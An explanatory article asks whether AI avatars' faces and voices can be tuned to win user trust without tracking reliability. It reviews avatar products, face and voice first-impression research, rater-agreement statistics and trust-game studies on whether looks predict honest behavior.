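# Can AI avatars be optimized to win trust through faces and voices that say nothing about reliability?

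## What does it mean for a trust cue to track nothing?

An AI avatar is the face, body or voice through which a company presents an AI system to its users. Suppose an airline puts one on its support page, and a customer named Ana asks how long she has to claim a refund. The system tells her fourteen days, but her fare allows only seven. Ben asks the same question about the same fare and gets the same sentence from the same AI model. But the airline is testing two avatars. Ana's has a slight smile and a voice that rises in pitch, while Ben's has a neutral mouth and a level voice. Ana believes the answer, claims on day ten and loses her money. Ben doubts it, looks up the fare rules and claims in time.

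The smile did not make the answer any more likely to be right. The smile and the rising pitch are trust cues, perceptible features that make someone or something seem more trustworthy. People turn such cues into judgments using trust heuristics, which are quick mental rules such as "a friendly face means well". A swap test is an experiment that keeps an AI's answers fixed and changes only its face, voice or manner. The airline unintentionally ran a very small one. Ana and Ben are invented, and only real swap tests can show whether users behave as they did. Their example illustrates the worry that developers could tune avatars to win trust through features that carry no information about whether the system deserves it.

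### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude, in this case Ana's expectation that the agent will tell her the truth and her willingness to depend on it. Trustworthiness is a property of whatever she trusts. For a support agent, it depends on how often its answers are right and whether the people behind it mean to serve the customer. Ana and Ben trusted the agent to different degrees, though it was equally trustworthy for both. Researchers mostly work with perceived trustworthiness, which is how trustworthy someone or something seems, and they usually measure it by asking people for a rating.

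People rely on an AI system when they act on its output, which they can do without trusting it. A traveler who distrusts the agent may follow its advice anyway because the phone line has a two-hour queue. Another may rate it highly and still check the fare rules out of habit. So a study in which a new face raises ratings does not by itself show that anybody acted differently.

Which answers a user relies on matters more than how many. Suppose the agent answers a hundred questions and gets eighty right. A discerning user follows the eighty right answers and rejects the other twenty. An indiscriminate user also follows eighty but picks them at random, so on average 64 are right and 16 are wrong. Only the discerning user shows calibrated reliance, which means relying on a system more when it is more likely to be right. A trust cue is useful if it helps the indiscriminate user behave more like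 the discerning one.

### Correlation, cue validity and consensus

Whether a cue can give that help depends on correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how far two quantities rise and fall together. For quantities $x$ and $y$ measured on the same set of cases, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages. The top line takes each case's distance from the average on both quantities, multiplies the two distances and adds up the products. The bottom line scales the total so that it cannot pass 1 or −1. A correlation near 1 means that cases above average on one quantity are reliably above average on the other. A correlation of zero means that knowing one quantity gives no straight-line help in guessing the other.

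Cue validity is how strongly a cue correlates with the quality people take it to indicate. Consensus is how much people agree in their judgments of a face or voice, whether or not those judgments are correct. Consensus is not evidence of validity. If three judges rate four support agents for trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 7 and agree on every agent's rating, their ratings could still be uncorrelated with how reliable the agents are.

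| Agent | Slight smile | Rating from every judge | Accuracy, if unrelated to the smile | Accuracy, if opposed to the smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 6 | 90% | 60% |
| B | Yes | 6 | 60% | 60% |
| C | No | 2 | 90% | 90% |
| D | No | 2 | 60% | 90% |

Consensus is perfect here, since any two judges' ratings correlate at 1. In the "unrelated" column, the average rating is 4 and the average accuracy is 75%. Multiplying each agent's deviations from these two averages gives +30, −30, −30 and +30. These products add up to zero, so neither the ratings nor the smile that drives them has any validity. In the "opposed" column, every product is −30 and the correlation is −1, so whenever the judges prefer a smiling agent to an unsmiling one, they all pick the less accurate of the two.

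The judges' agreement does show that they use the same cue in the same way, which is very useful to a designer. If half of all users liked a smile and the other half were put off by it, putting one on an avatar would gain the airline little. But a company can optimize for a feature that moves nearly everyone's rating in the same direction, and the feature works equally well whether its validity is high, zero or negative.

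### Why an avatar differs from a person

A human face belongs to the person who will keep or break the promise, so it can carry some information about reliability. An expression may reveal a mood or an intention, and a cheat has to bring the same face to the next deal, where somebody may recognize it. People's looks are weakly linked to their behavior at best, but both at least belong to the same person. An avatar's face is separate from the model that produces its answers, so the airline can delete the face Ana saw when she was promised fourteen days and keep running the model that made the mistake.

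This follows from how most avatars work. Tavus is a San Francisco company that sells video avatars to developers and businesses. In *Griffin*, its October 2026 announcement of a new model, it describes most real-time AI as a relay. One system transcribes the user's speech, a language model replies to the transcript, and other systems turn that reply into a voice and a face. Tavus' own conversational video product works this way. Tavus says that a language model works out what to say and a separate model, Phoenix-4, renders the facial behavior. It also says that Phoenix-4's successor, Phoenix-4.5, can produce an entirely new person from a single image, so changing an avatar's face takes only one picture.

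A little probability makes the consequence exact. Let $C$ be the event that an answer is correct, $W$ the words of the answer, and $F$ the face and voice that deliver it. If the rendering system receives only the words, plus a face and voice that somebody chose beforehand without regard to the answer, then

$$P(C \mid W, F) = P(C \mid W)$$

A user who has heard the avatar say "you have fourteen days" learns nothing more about whether that is true from how the avatar looked while saying it. A renderer might well make the avatar frown whenever the script contains "I'm not sure", and frowns would then correlate with less accurate answers. But someone who had read the transcript would still learn nothing more about accuracy from the frown.

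So an avatar's face has no validity as a cue to reliability unless someone ties the two together, for instance by basing the expression on a tested estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. Polish could still correlate with accuracy across the market for a while, because a company that can afford a good model may also pay for a handsome avatar. That correlation is probably weak and getting weaker, because a company with a poor model can rent its rendering from the same vendor.

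Developers can also change an AI system's manner without changing the underlying model. A system's persona is the character it presents, including its manner of speaking and any avatar, and a paragraph of instructions is often enough to set it. UC San Diego reported experiments in which interrogators held short text chats and then said which partner was human. When the models had instructions to adopt a persona, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. They picked the same models far less often without those instructions.

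### What avatars can do in late 2026

Google released Live Avatar on September 24, 2026, as an addition to Gemini 3.8 Live, the version of its Gemini model built for spoken conversation. Chang and Zheng (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar*, describe it as bringing "near real-time visual presence" to Gemini. It generates video live, matches lips and expressions to speech in 97 languages, and can fetch data or check a guest into a hotel during the conversation, as McNeal (2026) reported in *Google's new Gemini Live Avatars*. Only businesses with a Gemini Enterprise subscription can get it, so most people will encounter it in customer service. Those businesses will be able to choose a face from Google's library of preset avatars or create their own, according to Slashdot's *How Believable is Google's New 'Live Avatar' Capability?* (2026), which quotes The Verge. Gemini does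 the reasoning whichever face a business chooses.

Meta lets users choose the voice of Muse, the personal AI agent it introduced on September 8 (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). It added speech and an animated avatar on November 5 (Meta, *Give Your Muse a Voice*, 2026). *Meta's Muse AI agent gets a voice chat mode* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the feature is so far available only in the United States, on mobile, web and Mac. According to the full release, carried by WebWire as *Give Your Muse a Voice*, users can pick from hundreds of voices, including a New Yorker and a pirate, to suit their mood and can switch whenever they like. Few people will take a pirate's voice as a sign of accuracy, so choosing it is fairly harmless.

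The avatar's gestures raise more concern. Meta's release says that Muse's avatar "reacts while you talk, so you can tell it's following along." That amounts to a claim that the reactions are a valid cue of comprehension. They may well be a good sign that the system is receiving speech, but Meta offers no measurement of whether they indicate that it has understood the request.

Griffin, the most lifelike of the three, was announced by Tavus on October 1, and so far only selected testers can use it, in a reduced version. In Tavus's own study, 48% of participants thought they had been talking to a real person after a one-minute video call. No earlier system, including Tavus's own, had passed more than 2% of the time. Tavus notes that the participants did not know what they were talking to, which probably matters a good deal. An Android Police writer quoted on Slashdot, who knew that Gemini Live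 was a computer, found it fast and responsive in a voice conversation but at no point like another human being. The 48% measures how often Griffin passes for a person, not how often its answers are right, though people may well apply the heuristics they use on human faces more readily when they think the face is human.

Griffin also complicates the argument about swapped faces, because Tavus built it as a single system that takes in video and produces speech, expression and movement together, rather than as a relay. According to the Android Police writer, Gemini Live similarly works with raw audio throughout. In such systems the delivery can depend on more than the words, so the equation above need not hold. A pause before "fourteen days" might come from the same internal state that makes the answer shaky, which would make it a valid cue that nobody designed. But a system trained to pause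 and glance about as people do could also learn a convincing hesitation unrelated to its chances of being right. The architecture alone doesn't show which is true, so the validity of expression and timing in a unified system is unknown until someone measures it. For features a business or user picks from a menu, such as the shape of a face or the sound of a voice, validity is still zero by default.

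### Good faith, general accuracy and the present answer

"Reliability" has so far covered three things that a cue might track: the developer's good faith, the system's general accuracy, and the accuracy of its current answer. A cue's correlation with each is measured over a different set of cases, and a cue can be valid for one and uninformative about the others.

Good faith varies among developers. The airline might want its agent to help customers get refunds, or it might prefer that customers give up. The intentions that matter are those of people at the company, who never appear on the screen. A kind face would be a valid cue to those intentions only if it were more common among well-meaning companies than among the rest, and both can give their agents one at the same price.

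Overall accuracy varies from system to system. A company could make a face work somewhat like a trademark by using it only with models that had passed a demanding test, and users could then learn that answers from this face are right 95% of the time. The face would need protection from imitators, because a renderer can copy it from a single image. Users would also learn only the system's average accuracy from the face.

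A single system can be right in one answer and wrong in the next. A fixed feature, such as the shape of an avatar's jaw or the timbre of its voice, cannot track this variation because it stays the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Only something that changes during the conversation could, such as an expression, a change of pace or an explicit statement of doubt. Calibrated reliance depends most on the accuracy of the current answer. Even if the airline is honest and its agent is right 95% of the time, Ana loses her refund if the answer she relies on is wrong.

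Vendors tend to describe the benefits of a face in terms that leave all three open. Tavus writes that an AI system "builds trust and rapport" when it mirrors a user's tone and pace, and that real-time, face-to-face interaction "increases perceived competence". Both statements could be true of an avatar whether the model behind it is excellent or poor. Mirroring tracks the user's own tone and pace, which have no effect on how long a fare allows for a refund.

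## How fast do people judge trustworthiness from faces and voices, and how far do they agree?

Ana had probably formed an impression of the airline's avatar before it finished its greeting. Psychologists measure the speed of such impressions by limiting how long people see a face or hear a voice. They check whether hurried judgments match unhurried ones, or whether people given the same brief exposure agree with one another, but neither check shows whether the judgments are correct.

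### Brief glimpses of faces

For *First impressions*, Willis and Todorov (2006) ran five experiments, one each on attractiveness, likeability, trustworthiness, competence and aggressiveness. They showed participants unfamiliar faces for 100, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds and compared their ratings with ratings made without a time limit. The 100-millisecond judgments correlated highly with the untimed ratings on every trait, and longer exposure did not significantly raise the correlation. Extra time mainly made people more confident in their judgments.

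A face leaves a brief trace in the visual system after it vanishes from the screen, so participants may go on processing it for longer than the experimenter intended. To prevent this, experimenters immediately cover the face with a mask, a meaningless image in the same place. Willis and Todorov did not use masks, so their participants probably had somewhat more than 100 milliseconds to work with. Later researchers tried random black lines or a mosaic of face fragments. South Palomares and Young (2017), in *Facial first impressions of partner preference traits*, made a separate mask for each photograph. Their software broke the photograph into coarse and fine wave patterns and shifted them at random, which made the face unrecognizable but kept its colors, brightness and mix of coarse and fine detail.

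In the main timed experiment, thirty students rated everyday photographs of people of the opposite sex after seeing them for 33, 100 or 500 milliseconds. The researchers correlated each student's ratings with the average ratings of other people who had looked for as long as they liked. Trustworthiness ratings agreed with those averages more than chance would predict, even at 33 milliseconds. Across the three traits in the study, agreement improved modestly at 100 milliseconds and no further at 500.

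Some of the shortfall at 33 milliseconds may come from faces that participants missed. In a later experiment, South Palomares and Young found that people could tell a man's face from a woman's 95% of the time at 100 milliseconds but 86% at 33. That experiment also used composite faces, blended from photographs that earlier raters had scored high or low on a trait. People judged the trustworthiness of these clearer examples as consistently at 33 milliseconds as at 500.

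Todorov, Olivola and colleagues (2015) reviewed many such experiments in *Social Attributions from Faces* and concluded that seeing a face for 34 milliseconds is enough to form an impression, and that impressions stop changing after about 200 milliseconds. A video at 30 frames a second shows each frame for 33 milliseconds. If the results for photographs carry over to avatars, a user's first impression of the face could settle within about six frames, before the avatar has finished its first word.

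### From "hello" to a fraction of a vowel

A voice unfolds over time, so the closest equivalent to a glance at a face is a very short recording. For *How Do You Say 'Hello'?*, McAleer, Todorov and Belin (2014) recorded 64 Scottish speakers, half of them men, reading a telephone conversation in a neutral tone. They extracted the word "hello", which lasted about 390 milliseconds, and played the 64 clips to 320 people online. Each listener rated every voice on only one of ten traits, from 1 to 9, so that rating a voice as warm could not influence the same listener's rating of its trustworthiness.

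Ratings from the 28 listeners in the trustworthiness group had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93. Alpha is the measure of agreement that researchers in this field most often report, and it normally runs from 0 to 1. Trustworthiness ratings were also strongly correlated with likeability ratings (0.93 for male voices and 0.85 for female ones), although different people made them. Listeners who rate a "hello" for trustworthiness may therefore be reporting little more than how likeable the speaker seems.

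Lavan (2023), in *The Time Course of Person Perception From Voices*, used much shorter sounds. She trimmed recordings of 100 young adults holding the vowel "ah" to 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 or 800 milliseconds, a method called gating. Each of 618 listeners heard only one duration and rated the voices on three characteristics. Lavan treated agreement among listeners as the sign that an impression had formed.

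Listeners agreed strongly about age, gender and health after 25 milliseconds, and more time changed little. Agreement on trustworthiness rose from 0.64 to 0.78 at 800 milliseconds, and on attractiveness from 0.48 to 0.90. Agreement on dominance also built up gradually when Lavan analyzed the female voices alone. With men's voices included, it was above 0.81 at every duration, probably because listeners generally rate men's voices as more dominant and can recognize a man's voice almost at once.

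Lavan suggests that the quick impressions may shape the slower ones. For example, a listener who has already recognized a voice as a woman's might be inclined to find it trustworthy. The order in which agreement appeared in her experiment fits this idea but does not establish it. *Autistic adults form first impressions from voices in similar ways to non‐autistic adults* (2025) reports the same order in both groups of listeners at 50, 200 and 800 milliseconds, with age first and trustworthiness building up later.

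These experiments suggest that people take longer to settle on an impression of trustworthiness from a voice than from a face. But a held vowel has no words and almost no melody, so the experiments leave out much of what a customer would hear from a support agent.

### What the judgments respond to

People rate smiling faces as more trustworthy, and the effect extends to neutral faces, some of which resemble a happy expression and others a faintly angry one. According to Todorov and colleagues, these resemblances predict which traits raters will attribute to a neutral face. Trustworthy-looking faces also tend to be more feminine and older. Researchers missed the effect of age for some time because their computer-generated faces varied too little in age to reveal it, and they may have missed other cues for the same reason.

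Raters see adults with baby-like faces as honest, kind and warm, but also as naive and weak. A designer therefore could not just make a face older or younger and expect people to trust it more. People also evaluate atypical faces, those far from the average of the faces under consideration, more negatively.

McAleer and colleagues looked for acoustic features of voices that predicted a combined score for trustworthiness, likeability and warmth. Women's voices scored higher when the pitch rose from the first vowel of "hello" to the second, and lower when it fell. Men's voices scored higher when their average pitch was higher. Slightly rougher voices scored higher among both women and men. The features they identified explained 68% of the variation in scores among the women's voices and 49% among the men's.

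Other studies have not consistently replicated the results for pitch. Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann (2025), in *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?*, reviewed 24 studies and found inconclusive results for pitch alone. A study in Singapore linked trustworthiness to lower pitch and one in France linked it to higher pitch, while several others found no significant effect. The pattern of pitch across an utterance may matter more than its average. In one British study, voices seemed more trustworthy when pitch was high at the start and end and lower in the middle. The rising voice of Ana's avatar is therefore a plausible trust cue, but its effect could easily depend on the speaker, the words and the listener.

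Good looks affect both kinds of judgment through the attractiveness halo, the tendency to credit attractive people with other good qualities. Faces that look more trustworthy usually look more attractive too, but Todorov and colleagues describe a computer model that can make faces look more trustworthy and less attractive at the same time.

The halo also appears in voices. *Trusting the Voice?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that more attractive voices seem more trustworthy. But the relationship may differ between men's and women's voices. In the "hello" experiment, attractiveness correlated with the trust-and-warmth dimension at 0.74 for women's voices but only 0.29 for men's, which was too weak to distinguish from chance. In men's voices, attractiveness correlated mainly with dominance.

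### Why a passing smile looks like a character trait

The leading explanation for these effects is that people overgeneralize from cues that are useful elsewhere. The psychologist Paul Secord set out the idea in 1958, and Leslie Zebrowitz and her colleagues later developed it. For example, a smile is fairly good evidence that someone is friendly at that moment, but people also treat it as evidence that she is a friendly person in general. They make the same inference from a resting face that merely resembles a smiling one.

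Secord proposed several related shortcuts. People place a face in a category, such as women or the elderly, and apply their beliefs about that category. They also transfer the qualities of people they know to strangers who look like them, so a man who resembles a kind uncle seems kinder. They may also draw inferences from accessories, as when raters judge people in glasses to be more intelligent.

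Todorov and colleagues report that different photographs of one person produce different judgments of character, as we would expect if people read lasting character from passing states. In one study, photographers took pictures of the same models on several occasions without telling them what expression to make. Across seven kinds of judgment, ratings varied about as much between pictures of one person as between different people, or more. The least extroverted-looking person had at least one picture that looked more extroverted than a picture of the most extroverted-looking person.

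This fits the theory well but may overstate how firmly people hold such beliefs, because participants asked to rate a stranger's character from a photograph have no other information. There is also less evidence for voices. McAleer and colleagues thought the link between vocal emotion and perceived personality still needed direct tests, and *Behind a Voice There is a Speaker* (2025) says only that listeners "may" extend such associations to unemotional speech.

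If the theory is right, people's trust heuristics make some sense in the setting where they learned them, because a person's smile usually reflects a passing mood. An avatar can smile without any mood behind it.

The theory also suggests why people would agree on some judgments and disagree on others. Todorov and colleagues think that inferences from masculinity and femininity are probably universal, that the effect of typicality varies by culture, and that the effect of resemblance to people we know varies from person to person. Two users could therefore agree that a smile looks friendly but disagree about whether the face looks trustworthy, because it reminds only one of them of a former boss.

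### How much of a judgment is shared

To find out how much agreement there is, researchers can divide the variation in a set of ratings into parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{shared} + \text{personal} + \text{rater} + \text{residual}$$

The shared part reflects differences between voices that listeners generally agree on, as when Ana and Ben both find one voice more trustworthy than another. The personal part reflects stable differences in taste, as when Ana consistently trusts husky voices and Ben clear ones. The rater part reflects some people's tendency to give every voice high or low marks. The residual is inconsistency, such as Ben giving the same recording a 6 and later a 4. Researchers must have everyone rate every voice at least twice to tell stable personal taste from random inconsistency.

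In *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, Lavan and Sutherland (2024) measured how much of people's impressions is shared and how much is personal, using 993 participants and 156 voices. In their first experiment, German speakers rated either 84 studio recordings of "Guten Morgen" or 84 photographs of faces, with about 30 people rating each characteristic. Shared and personal impressions contributed similar amounts to trustworthiness ratings for both voices and faces.

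The second experiment used clips of 72 Canadian and Australian television presenters, athletes and other minor celebrities talking naturally for two or three seconds. British participants either heard the sound or watched the silent video. This time, the personal part of the trustworthiness ratings for voices was larger than the shared part. Lavan and Sutherland think that natural speech gave listeners more to judge by their own tastes. They conclude that, across both experiments, the shared part was clearly larger than the personal part only for ratings of gender and age.

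They kept their estimate of the personal part cautious by leaving out the rater part, since a person who marks everyone low might be distrustful or might just use the scale differently. Voices also had a larger residual than faces on most characteristics, which means listeners were less consistent. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, also found that shared and personal taste explained similar amounts of variation in judgments of facial trustworthiness, though with only ten raters per trait.

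These findings seem to clash with the alpha of 0.93 for "hello", but an average over many people hides their differences. Suppose that the shared and personal parts of a rating each have a variance of 1, that the residual has a variance of 2, and that nobody is unusually harsh or lenient. Two people's ratings have only the shared part in common, so they correlate at

$$r = \frac{1}{1+1+2} = 0.25$$

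Now average the ratings of $k$ people. Their personal tastes and inconsistencies partly cancel out, while the shared part remains. The averages of two separate panels of $k$ people would correlate at

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

Alpha estimates this second number. The last column of the table assumes that ratings follow a bell curve.

| People in each panel | Correlation between two panels' averages | Chance that both panels prefer the same one of two faces |
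|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 78% |
| 30 | 0.91 | 86% |
| 100 | 0.97 | 92% |

Two people agree about trustworthiness only slightly more often than they would by chance, but two panels of thirty agree most of the time, even though no individual's taste has changed. Kramer and colleagues therefore criticize the use of alpha, which a researcher can raise just by recruiting more raters.

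The formula can also estimate agreement between individuals from the agreement of a panel. An alpha of 0.93 from 28 listeners implies that any two of them correlate at roughly 0.3 on average. In Lavan's gating experiment, each panel had between 22 and 36 listeners, so an agreement of 0.78 at 800 milliseconds implies only about 0.1 for individuals. That figure is especially low partly because her measure also counts it as disagreement when some listeners give higher ratings overall than others. *The Nonlinear and Gender-Related Relationships of Face Attractiveness and Typicality With Perceived Trustworthiness* (2021) shows the same contrast between group and individual agreement for faces. Alphas were 0.98 or 0.99 for trustworthiness, attractiveness and typicality, yet individual raters agreed less with their group about trustworthiness than about the other two traits.

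Researchers only partly understand what produces these personal tastes. Lavan and Sutherland cite twin studies suggesting that individual experience shapes tastes in faces more than genes do. People also differ in their beliefs about which traits go together, such as whether confident people are usually honest. In *Conceptual trait associations predict impressions of highly variable faces* (2025), those beliefs correlated at 0.36 with people's own impressions of faces, which accounts for about 13% of the variation.

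A company with a million customers can still benefit greatly from using the face that a large panel prefers, because that face will gain some trust overall even though many customers would have chosen another. But the company could gain more by fitting the face to each customer. If shared and personal taste account for equal amounts of the variance in trustworthiness ratings, and the company knows each customer's taste, choosing the best of several faces for each person would increase perceived trustworthiness by about 40% more than choosing the best single face for everyone. Meta's Muse already lets users do some of this fitting themselves by choosing among hundreds of voices.

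### Agreement across cultures

Most of the raters in these experiments were British or German, and most of the faces were White. Kramer and colleagues review studies of more diverse groups. Black, White and Asian raters gave similar ratings to the same faces, and Americans' ratings were similar to those of Chinese or Korean raters. When Americans and the Tsimane, an isolated people of the Bolivian Amazon, rated one another's faces, agreement on warmth, attractiveness and dominance was relatively high both within and between the two groups. Warmth is close to trustworthiness but is a separate rating.

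The overall structure of the judgments also seems fairly similar across cultures. Oosterhof and Todorov (2008), in *The functional basis of face evaluation*, found that two dimensions summarize how people judge neutral faces: valence (whether a person seems safe to approach) and dominance. Ratings of trustworthiness track valence closely. *The Effect of the Intensity of Happy Expression on Social Perception of Chinese Faces* describes research in which Chinese raters also used valence, but had a broader dimension, "capability", in place of dominance.

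People may also read faces alike but act on them differently. American and Japanese raters could each predict the other country's election results from the candidates' faces. Apparent power best predicted success in America, while apparent warmth predicted it in Japan. Kramer and colleagues add that people favor faces of their own race and that cultures differ somewhat in how they interpret smiles, so one smiling avatar may not suit every market. Studies of this kind often report agreement as an alpha or compare group averages, so individuals in different countries probably agree much less than the reported figures suggest.

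Lavan and McGettigan (2023) conclude in *A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices* that first impressions of voices are consistent across languages and across what the speaker says. But the evidence on trustworthiness in particular comes from few places. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues reviewed 24 studies, of which fifteen took place in Britain or the United States and only three in Asia. They found none from Africa or South America, although two did not make their location clear.

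## Do people who look or sound trustworthy behave better?

Strangers can agree that a face looks honest and still be wrong about the person. To check their judgment, researchers need a record of how that person behaved. They often get one from the trust game, which the economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995. One player decides whether to send money to a stranger. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the stranger decides how much to give back.

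In *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022) ran a version in Zurich in which both players started with 12 Swiss francs. The sender could keep everything or send 10 francs, which the experimenters tripled to 30. The partner could return any part of the 30.

| What happens | Sender ends with | Partner ends with |
|---|---|---|
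| Sender keeps the money | 12 | 12 |
| Sender sends 10, partner returns nothing | 2 | 42 |
| Sender sends 10, partner returns 10 | 12 | 32 |
| Sender sends 10, partner returns 15 | 17 | 27 |

The partner earns most by keeping everything and faces no penalty for it, so researchers use the amount returned as a measure of trustworthiness. This measure is narrow because the partner has made no promise, and someone who keeps the money a stranger risked might still answer Ana's question about refunds honestly.

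### Thirty-one partners in Zurich

The researchers first had 31 people play as partners. In each of five rounds, the partners stated how much they would return if a sender gave them money, without knowing whether the sender had. They returned 6.78 francs on average, and nine of them never returned anything. The researchers photographed them with neutral expressions and cropped out hair and earrings. In Study 1, 131 students then played as senders, one round with each partner, seeing only the partner's photograph. The researchers paid out one randomly chosen round in real money.

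For 75 of the senders, the researchers altered the photographs. Software moved the shape of each face 30% of the way toward a computer-generated face that looked either trustworthy or untrustworthy, and each sender saw one version of each partner. The trustworthy version multiplied the odds of sending money by 2.7, which would turn a 50% chance into 73%. Both versions of a face represented the same partner, with the same record of returns, so the extra trust did not reflect the partner's behavior.

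The other 56 senders saw the original photographs, and their partners' looks swayed them too. When a partner's average trustworthiness rating was one standard deviation higher, the odds that a sender trusted them were 1.74 times as high. When a partner's actual returns were one standard deviation higher, the odds were 1.05 times as high, which is too close to 1 to distinguish from no effect. If a partner had an even chance of being trusted, the higher rating would raise that chance to 64%, and the higher returns would raise it to 51%.

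These senders earned 257 francs on average, counting the 10 francs at stake in each of the 31 rounds. Tossing a coin would have earned them 260 francs and sending every time 210. Never sending would have earned 310, because the partners as a group returned less than the senders risked. The senders trusted 54% of the time, and trusting that often at random would have earned about 256 francs, so seeing the photographs gained them roughly one franc over the whole game. If they had known the partners' average return and therefore refused them all, they would have earned 53 francs more than they did.

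One small sign of accuracy came from the trustworthiness ratings that senders gave each face after the game. These ratings had a slight positive association with what the partners had returned (a standardized coefficient of 0.078, p = .004). But the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses account for the data, favored no association by about 10 to 1. The two results can conflict because the method Jaeger and colleagues used penalizes any extra term that improves a model's fit only slightly.

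Senders might also hand over money because they feel they ought to trust people, whatever they expect to get back. In Study 2, the researchers therefore paid 266 other students to guess what each partner had returned, without sending any money themselves. Of these students, 174 saw the cropped faces and 92 saw the full photographs. Neither group's guesses were related to what the partners had returned, and the small association between ratings and returns did not reappear in either group.

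Neither senders nor guessers were more accurate when they felt more confident in their estimates. *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy* (2025) links greater confidence in one's impressions of faces to a habit of relying on intuition.

The weak point of the Zurich experiments is that hundreds of students judged the faces of only 31 partners. If looks and behavior correlated at 0.14 among people in general, a researcher would need about 400 faces for an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiments are good evidence that people can't judge faces well enough to make money in this game, but much weaker evidence that they have no ability at all.

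### The case for slight accuracy

Researchers who argue that people can detect trustworthiness from faces claim an accuracy of only about 55%, according to Jaeger and colleagues, where guessing would give 50%. Bonnefon, De Neys and Hopfensitz (2012) reported five trust-game studies in *The Modular Nature of Trustworthiness Detection* and concluded that people have a "genuine and effortless ability" to read trustworthiness from strangers' faces. More intelligent people were no better at it. People did worse when the photographs included hair and clothing, apparently because these led them to rely on conscious judgments, which were inaccurate. Most people still preferred those photographs. The same team tested very brief exposures in *Split-second trustworthiness detection from faces in an economic game* and again described the process as fast and intuitive.

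On this account, gut decisions about money should be more accurate than deliberate ratings, but in Zurich only the ratings showed any trace of accuracy.

The choice of photographs also makes some of the supporting results hard to interpret. In *Adolescents gradually improve at detecting trustworthiness*, De Neys, Hopfensitz and Bonnefon (2015) had 540 Belgian teenagers play a trust game with 14 photographed adults, using imaginary money because the schools would not allow real payments. Eighteen-year-olds trusted 56% of the partners who had shared equally and 36% of those who had kept everything, so they were right about 60% of the time. Thirteen-year-olds trusted 48% and 41% respectively, so they were right just over half the time.

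But the researchers had picked the six most recognizable sharers and the six most recognizable cheats, balanced by sex, from a larger set that adults had already judged. That suited their question, which was how the skill changes with age, but it provides little evidence of how often people would be right about an unselected stranger. Jaeger and colleagues point out that several studies in this line used the same set of photographs, so their results are not independent. Studies also disagree about when people judge accurately. Bonnefon's team found better accuracy for women's faces and only in cropped pictures, while another team found it for men's faces in uncropped ones.

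### What the pooled correlations measure

*Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, 2021) combined the available studies in two meta-analyses, which found correlations of 0.14 across faces and 0.27 across perceivers. The two correlations answer different questions, so the larger one is not a more optimistic estimate of the same relationship.

Researchers calculate a correlation across faces by averaging everybody's ratings of each face and testing whether the higher-rated faces belong to people who behaved better. They measure accuracy across perceivers by scoring each perceiver separately and testing whether the scores tend to be above chance. This second result depends on both how far and how consistently perceivers beat chance. For example, if chance is 50% and perceivers are right 52.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage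 points, the average is 0.28 standard deviations above chance. One standard conversion turns that into a correlation of 0.27, even though the typical perceiver is right only slightly more often than chance.

When perceivers all judge the same photographs, their accuracy depends partly on which faces were chosen. If the friendliest faces in a set of twelve happen to belong to generous people, everyone who favors friendly faces will beat chance, and recruiting more perceivers will only make the result look more certain. The correlation across faces is therefore the better guide to how well a person would judge the next stranger.

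A correlation of 0.14 is easier to grasp as a rate of correct choices. Take two people at random and ask whether the one who looks more trustworthy really is. If looks and trustworthiness both follow bell curves and correlate at $r$, then the difference between the two people in looks and the difference in trustworthiness also correlate at $r$. The chance that both differences point the same way is

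$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

For $r = 0.14$ this gives 54.5%, so choosing by face yields about one more correct choice in every 22 pairs than guessing would. The 54.5% is almost the same as the 55% from the trust-game studies, although that figure concerns decisions about one partner at a time. The two camps disagree about whether people are wrong 45% or 50% of the time, which is a smaller difference than their papers' titles suggest.

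Those five points would make little difference to a sender under the Zurich payoffs. Suppose half of all partners return 15 francs and half return nothing. Trusting a generous partner gains the sender 5 francs, and trusting a cheat loses 10. A sender who judges 55% of each kind correctly loses about 0.88 francs per partner on average. That is better than tossing a coin, which loses 1.25, but worse than trusting nobody, which loses nothing.

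Foo and colleagues similarly conclude that the accuracy is "unlikely to be of practical utility". They add that most studies came from Western countries. In their analysis across perceivers, accuracy was higher for aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness than for honesty, criminality or the return of money. Even the higher accuracy looks fragile. In *Men's Sexual Faithfulness Judgments May Contain a Kernel of Truth*, men who saw pairs of women picked the more faithful one more often than chance, but men who rated the women one at a time showed no accuracy.

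### Cheating students and convicted executives

Trustworthy behavior includes more than returning money to a stranger. Rule, Krendl and colleagues (2013), in *Accuracy and Consensus in Judgments of Trustworthiness From Faces*, photographed 46 students and later gave each one a test alone in a room. They offered $100 for the best score and told the students to stop when a timer rang after five minutes. An experimenter watched through a one-way mirror behind blinds. Twenty-six students kept working after the timer rang.

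Fifty students at another university then rated the photographs. They agreed well as a group (alpha = 0.92), but their ratings of trustworthiness correlated with cheating at only 0.06 and did not predict how long the cheaters kept cheating. The same raters did better on other traits. Their ratings of extraversion correlated at 0.30 with the students' self-descriptions, and their ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.28 with the test scores, though the second result just missed the usual threshold for significance. The raters could evidently learn something about the students from the photographs, but nothing that helped them identify cheaters.

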